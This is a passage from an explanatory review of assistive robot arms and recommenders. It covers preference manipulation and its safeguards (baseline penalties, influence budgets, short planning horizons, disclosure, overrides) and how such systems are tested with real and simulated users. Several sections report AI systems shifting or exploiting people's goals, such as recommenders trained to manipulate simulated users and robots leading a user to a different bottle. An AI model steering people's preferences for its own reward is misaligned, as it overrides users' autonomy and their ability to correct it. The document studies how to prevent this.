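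The robot may still change the person's goal by accident. Suppose the arm drifts right because that path is easier, and the person gives in and starts to push right. A robot that keeps updating its belief will help with the bottle on the right, while one that never updates will keep helping with the original goal, which the person may have dropped for good reasons. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) tested the second policy in simulation and found that stronger anchoring to past preferences lowered people's overall welfare under a range of conditions, and that faster updating could offset part of the loss. But a robot that updates quickly will also adopt any change it caused.

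*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also cites a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew to weigh the values of past, present and anticipated future selves. In the drinks example, always bringing the left bottle is better than always bringing the right one only if the original goal has more than 60 percent of the weight. The example gives no basis for choosing that weight, and the future self who wants the right bottle exists only if the robot changes the person's goal.

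### Penalising departures from a baseline

A robot can instead predict how it will change people's goals and be penalized for shifting them away from what they would have been without it. This allows ordinary changes of mind but discourages the robot from exploiting them. The table-clearing study, by contrast, penalized the robot for disagreeing with the person, and the penalty stopped once the person gave in.

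Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested the idea on simulated users. A neural network learned from past recommendations and choices to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. The penalised recommender maximised the sum of three ratings of the items users chose, based on their current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender. The results below come from recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users.

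| Preferences used for the rating | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The higher sum is expected, because the penalised recommender trained to maximise it. The 30 percent fall in the rating by current preferences is more informative. When the recommenders trained on the learned model of users instead, the sums were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, so the method tolerated some error in its predictions. But the experimenters designed the simulated users so that a recommender would benefit from manipulating them, and real preferences may be much harder to predict.

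For a robot arm, it is not obvious what the baseline should be. Some users could reach neither bottle without the arm, so what they would want in its absence may say little about what they want from it. Kanwal and Tran let the designer choose a baseline policy π₀ to suit the setting, such as a human tutor in education. They then limit the total gap between the preferences expected under the robot's policy π and under the baseline:

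Σ d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ B,

where d is a measure of distance and B is an "influence budget". A second limit applies to the gap at each step.

The formula compares averages, which can hide large changes. Suppose θ runs from 0 for the left bottle to 1 for the right, and a person with no preference starts at 0.5. A robot that is equally likely to push θ all the way to 0 or to 1 leaves the average at 0.5 and uses none of its budget.

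Kanwal and Tran add further conditions, including that the person should endorse the outcome afterwards and that the robot should not worsen false beliefs. Bob the believer would probably pass the first condition, for the same reason that the final objective fails, but the second could rule out his conversion if the theories are false. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They do not specify the distance measure or the limits, and they have not tested the framework.

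Any such penalty also has to distinguish changed preferences from noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices within and across sessions. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, people departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. Someone who departs from their usual answer at random 10 percent of the time will give different answers on two occasions 18 percent of the time, even if their preferences haven't changed.

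Nobody tried to influence these participants, so the study gives a rough idea of how much answers vary on their own. Some participants seemed to answer more randomly, while others came to consider fewer factors. Keswani and colleagues argue that alignment should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those from fatigue, but they found that choices alone reveal little about why someone's answers changed.

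### Planning over a shorter horizon

A robot cannot plan to exploit a change in preferences if its plan ends before the change brings any benefit. The system in Bob's case leaves him alone if it plans only one or two steps ahead. The arm that serves drinks could plan each delivery separately. It could then work out a full path around the jug without accepting a bad rating now to get better ones later.

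Short horizons do not prevent influence that brings immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts users at first but erodes their trust. A recommender that plans one step ahead shows it, while one with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. They also prove that long horizons can cause influence in a simple deterministic setting, where a person can switch irreversibly from one set of preferences to another. If the switch raises the long-run average reward, a system with the real-time objective will cause it once the horizon is long enough.

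A system that chooses one step at a time can also end up acting as if it planned further ahead. A recommender may choose only the next video but score it by the predicted length of the whole session. Each time it retrains on its own results, its predictions include the effects of its later choices. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning the whole session. A robot arm that chose each movement by the person's predicted satisfaction at the end of the day could acquire the same incentive as one that planned the whole day.

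### Disclosure and consent

Telling people what the robot is trying to do lets them object before it changes their goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues that a robot with a suitable objective would do this without a separate rule. The proposed robot tries to preserve people's power to reach a range of possible goals, so it should gain little by changing their current goal. Under this analysis, such a robot would ask for confirmation, because people make mistakes; make binding commitments, because people plan better when they know how it will react; and avoid offering so many options that people choose badly. These are theoretical predictions, not results from people using a robot.

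Disclosure conflicts with some methods of influence. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) notes that predictable movement builds trust, while recent methods maintain influence over repeated encounters by making the robot unpredictable. It treats the balance between influence and trust as the main design choice. But people can trust a robot without agreeing to let it change their goals. The table-clearing study also showed that a warning does not always prevent influence.

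Consent also doesn't settle which version of the person has the authority to give it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant keeps to her first request, it overrules the person it is now serving, but if it follows the second, Alice cannot use it to protect herself from temptation. Asking her again at the end doesn't solve the problem either, because the assistant may get her sincere approval by having soothed her worries about her health.

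### An override

The strongest argument for an override is that it works even when the robot's model of the person is wrong. If a push on the joystick always stops the arm, the person can prevent an unwanted movement whether the robot has misread their goal, mispredicted their reaction or judged another bottle to be better. Takeover was also the most popular rule in Zhou and colleagues' tests on a real arm.

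An override protects people only while they still disagree with the robot. Someone who has come to want the right bottle has no reason to stop the arm from bringing it, whatever changed their mind. An override also lets a person's present wishes overrule their earlier ones, which is what Alice was trying to prevent. To address this, the arm could still stop at any push, but ask for confirmation or wait a while before fetching something the person had earlier told it to refuse.

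## Testing with real and simulated people

An override helps only if the person notices the robot's mistake in time and can push hard enough to stop it. Designers have to test whether people manage this and whether the rest of the assistance is worth having.

### What the usual measures miss

Most studies combine measurements of the task with a questionnaire, and each measure leaves something out.

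| Measure | How researchers take it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | Seconds until the task is finished | How hard the task felt, and whether the person got what they first wanted |
| Input effort | Time on the joystick, size of pushes, number of mode switches | The effort of watching the robot and anticipating its mistakes |
| Idle time | Time in which the person gives no input or waits for the robot | Whether the person is content, confused or has given up |
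| Collisions | Number of contacts, or time spent too close | Rare accidents, and how serious they would be |
| Trust | Questionnaire ratings | Whether the robot deserves the trust |
| Sense of control | Ratings of statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement" | Whether having control helped the person reach the goal |

Completion time can be a poor guide to how hard people find a task, especially for the people who need the robot. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020), 8 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without steered a robot arm through everyday tasks such as pouring cereal. The correlation between completion time and perceived difficulty was 0.55 in the uninjured group but only 0.29 in the injured group. The smoothness of the gripper's path was a better guide in both groups. The injured participants were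 18 years older on average, so injury may not explain the whole difference between the groups.

A small study with no collisions is weak evidence of safety. A robot that collides in one trial out of ten still has a 4 percent chance of completing 30 trials without a collision.

### Faster but less liked

People can like a robot less even when it helps them finish sooner. Users in Javdani and colleagues' grasping study leaned towards blending even though they recognised it was slower. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked speed with satisfaction.

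*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* by Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) describes a similar result from *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012). Over three weeks, people with spinal cord injuries either steered a robot arm manually or supervised it while it worked alone. Supervising took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. Javdani and colleagues note that completion times in that study did not differ.

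Collier and colleagues then measured how assistance affects people's sense of control. They asked 24 people to steer an arm to a can while the blending weight ranged from 0 to 1. As the robot's share rose, people felt less in control and the gripper took a shorter path. The robot knew the target throughout, so wrong guesses about the goal cannot explain why people felt less in control. In some trials with a large robot share, the path was close to the shortest possible and people still rated their control above neutral.

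Letting people set the assistance themselves shows their preferences more directly than a rating does, but the starting value can bias the result. Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial for the robot's share that started at 0.5, and the average setting was close to 0.5 in 54 percent of trials. In two-thirds of trials, participants did not change the setting along the way. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, tuned the assistance to their liking. According to Collier and colleagues, these participants chose settings that did not perform best, even after trying the one that did.

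### Simulated people who match the robot's model

Simulated people are cheap to test with and don't get tired. But a designer who generates them with the same model that the robot uses for inference is assuming that the model is right.

Suppose the two-bottle robot assumes β = 1 and heads for a bottle after the first sideways push. If the simulated people also follow the softmax model with β = 1, that push points to the bottle they want 88 percent of the time, as the robot expects. The figure falls to 73 percent if the simulated people have β = 0.5, and to 12 percent if they think the joystick is reversed. Running more trials with the matching people would only confirm the 88 percent. The level-k simulations of Ascencio Trejo and colleagues had this weakness, since every simulated person used a policy from the robot's own bank.

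One remedy is to test the robot on models of people that were not used to design it. A designer with five models of human error can design the robot using four of them, test it on the fifth, and repeat this with each model left out in turn. The worst of the five results matters more than the average, because the designer does not know which model real users resemble. The test still covers only errors that somebody thought to model.

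Recordings of real people can include errors that nobody modelled. *HARMONIC* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2018) contains about five hours of data from 24 novices who used a joystick to position a fork above one of three marshmallows. Each person completed five trials at each of four levels of assistance, from none to full robot control, for 480 trials in total. The data include joystick commands, eye movements, the arm's position and the probability the robot assigned to each marshmallow being the goal. A researcher can run a new inference method on the same joystick commands and compare its probabilities with the original ones. If the method needs training data, it should be tested on different people from those it was trained on, since trials from the same person are likely to resemble each other.

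Recordings are much less useful for testing the robot's help, because a recorded person cannot react to it. If a new robot turns the fork earlier than the original did, the person's next recorded push was a response to an arm in a different position. The person's true goal can also be uncertain. In the trials with full robot control, the fork may have ended up above a marshmallow because the robot guessed wrong.

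### Searching for failures

Random simulations can easily miss the unusual situations in which a robot fails. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, looked for such situations with an algorithm called MAP-Elites. They described each scenario by two numbers, such as the distance between two bottles and how far the person's steering strays from a straight line. They then divided the possible combinations into a grid and searched it as follows:

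1. Simulate 100 random scenarios and store them in the cells they belong to.
2. Pick a stored scenario at random and slightly change the bottles' positions and the person's steering.
3. Simulate the new scenario and record how long the robot takes to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds.
4. Store the new scenario if its cell is empty or if the robot took longer than in the scenario already there.
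5. Go back to step 2.

After 10,000 simulations, the search had filled 63 percent of the cells, compared with 48 percent for random sampling and 39 percent for an optimiser that looked only for the worst cases. The simulated person steered through a series of points on the way to the bottle, with sideways errors of up to 5 centimetres, so their behaviour did not come from the robot's softmax model.

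With hindsight optimization, the robot predictably went to the wrong bottle when the bottles were close together and the person steered badly. But it also failed with a person who steered almost perfectly if the bottle they wanted stood close behind the other. The arm reached the front bottle on its way and stayed there, although the person kept steering towards the one behind.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two causes. In Javdani and colleagues' model, the cost falls as the gripper nears an object, which made the robot almost certain that the person wanted the front bottle. The simulated person also pushed more gently near each point on the path, so the robot's command could cancel the push. Removing the fall in cost fixed both failures they examined. A push at full strength would also have freed the arm, but a real user would have had to fight the robot. They suggest shrinking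 the zone in which the cost falls when objects are close together, or allowing for the chance that the person changes goals.

They also confirmed Trautman's warning that blending two safe commands can cause a collision. Using a real arm and a joystick, they reproduced some of the failures they had found.

Each cell in such a grid keeps only the worst scenario found, so the share of failures in the grid is not a failure rate. The search is useful because it can reach situations that a user study leaves out. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) gives the example of a cooking robot that performs well with every participant in a study but would drop a pot of boiling water in a home where the stove is far from the sink.

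### Testing whether the robot changed the goal

The usual measures can count a change of goal as a success. If the robot leads someone from the left bottle to the right one and then fetches it quickly, the completion time is good and the person may be satisfied. A test for goal change could have three parts:

- Before the task, each participant privately writes down which bottle they want. The choice should matter to them, for example because they will drink what the arm brings.
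- Researchers randomly assign each participant to the robot under test or to one that only assists. The second group shows how often people switch without being influenced.
- Afterwards, participants choose again with no robot present and say whether they are glad of the outcome. Someone who goes back to their first choice probably gave in to the robot without changing their mind.

The influence may have produced the person's endorsement, as in Bob's case, but asking again a few days later would at least show whether the endorsement lasts.

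Suppose 10 percent of people switch with the assisting robot, and the researchers want to detect a rate of 40 percent with the other. For a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the number of people needed per robot is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.1)² ≈ 29.

More careful formulas give between 32 and 38 people per robot, so a reasonable plan is 35 per robot, or 70 in total. With 12 per robot, the chance of detecting the difference is at most about 40 percent. About 17 per robot was enough for the table-clearing study because the difference it found was much larger.

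Measuring whether people endorse a switch takes more participants, because only those who switched can endorse it. If 14 of 35 people switch and half of them are glad they did, the margin of error on that proportion is about 26 percentage points either way.

A home study shows why the comparison group matters. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) recorded the goals of a man with quadriplegia before he used a feeding robot for five days. One goal was to eat breakfast while working. The robot needed too much of his attention for him to do both, and by the end of the study he had decided that food was worth his attention. He may have reconsidered what mattered to him or adjusted his goals to what the robot could do. A study of one person with one robot cannot show which of these happened.

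### Disabled users and home trials

Much of the evidence on assistive robots comes from people who do not need them. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about half of the user studies in this field include people with the relevant disabilities. Disabled people can find it difficult to travel to a laboratory, and they are underrepresented among the college students whom researchers often recruit. Recruiting eight people with motor impairments for *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) took five months. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) proposes a more accessible way to control a robot but tested it on 20 people without disabilities.

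Researchers can avoid the travel problem by taking the robot to a place that disabled people already visit. For *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), Goldau, Pascher and colleagues set up a robot arm at a trade fair for rehabilitation and care, where 24 wheelchair users completed 81 trials in sessions of about an hour. The system suggested useful directions of movement, and had proved workable in earlier tests with non-disabled people. The wheelchair users also succeeded in most trials, though they needed different input devices. The study did not compare the system with ordinary manual control, so it does not show how much the assistance helped.

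Before the home trial, six people with motor impairments each ate one meal with the feeding robot on a university campus. One of them was the man who later used it at home. A typical bite took between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities eating by themselves. Researchers had to step in at least once during every meal. Usability grades ranged from F to A+. The F came from a man who already had a good way of feeding himself, so an average grade would have hidden this difference in need.

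At home, the robot picked up at least 80 percent of the bites by itself in only five of the ten meals. The man steered it himself when its automatic movements failed. He expected to take three times as long as with a caregiver, but called feeding himself "weirdly empowering", a benefit that completion time doesn't measure.

*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-day study in the home of one man with no movement or feeling in his hands. Sleeves on his forearms detected faint muscle signals, which he used to steer a mobile robot. His tasks took between 2 and 13 minutes. Able-bodied people using a similar interface in a laboratory had averaged 3 to 5 minutes, although their tasks were different.

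Assistance helped the participant most over long distances. Fetching a drink from the kitchen took 738 seconds in the one trial without assistance and an average of 517 seconds in two trials with it. For nearby objects, manual control was sometimes just as fast. In one trial, the robot mistook a cup for its lid, which helped make the task 75 seconds slower than with manual control. He learned to give more specific instructions, such as "energy drink" instead of "can". The researchers introduced the assistance late in the study, so some of the apparent benefit may come from practice.

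Results from people with and without disabilities sometimes agree. In *WAFFLE* (2025), a study of when a feeding robot should offer the next bite, most of the 15 participants preferred timing based on wearable sensors, and a later group with motor impairments strongly supported this result. Nejati Javaremi and Argall found that spinal cord injury made little difference to how people gave commands, apart from how often they used the joystick. Volunteers without disabilities may therefore be adequate for testing how an interface handles commands, but they are a poor guide to how hard a task feels or how much help is welcome.

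### Small samples and single sessions

Small samples are common in this field. Dragan and Srinivasa, Zurek and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues each tested between 8 and 12 people. *Evaluating Assistive Technologies on a Trade Fair* (2024) reports that studies of assistive robots tend to have either few participants from the target group or very few participants overall. Small samples also occur outside research on assistive arms. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024), a review of research on people and machines that adapt to each other, lists studies with 1, 2 and 7 participants, as well as several with more than 100.

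A study in which twelve people each try two robots can detect a large difference in speed. It has an 80 percent chance of doing so if the average difference is about 0.9 times its standard deviation across people. It will often miss smaller differences, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the two robots are equally good.

Testing people in a single session can miss how they improve with practice. The man in Yang and colleagues' study became about 33 seconds faster each day at fetching a cup and drinking from it without assistance. Practice can also make people like the robot's assistance more. One of Javdani and colleagues' participants disliked hindsight optimization at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved.

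Participants took part only once in the studies by Nejati Javaremi and Argall and by Goldau and colleagues, and in the campus feeding study. The two recent home trials lasted 5 and 12 days but had one participant each. The University of Utah's *U researchers join NSF center that studies how robots and people learn* (September 2026) describes a plan for longer studies. With $30 million over five years from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 39 researchers at six universities will study how people and assistive robots adapt to each other over weeks, months or years in homes, hospitals and assisted-living residences.
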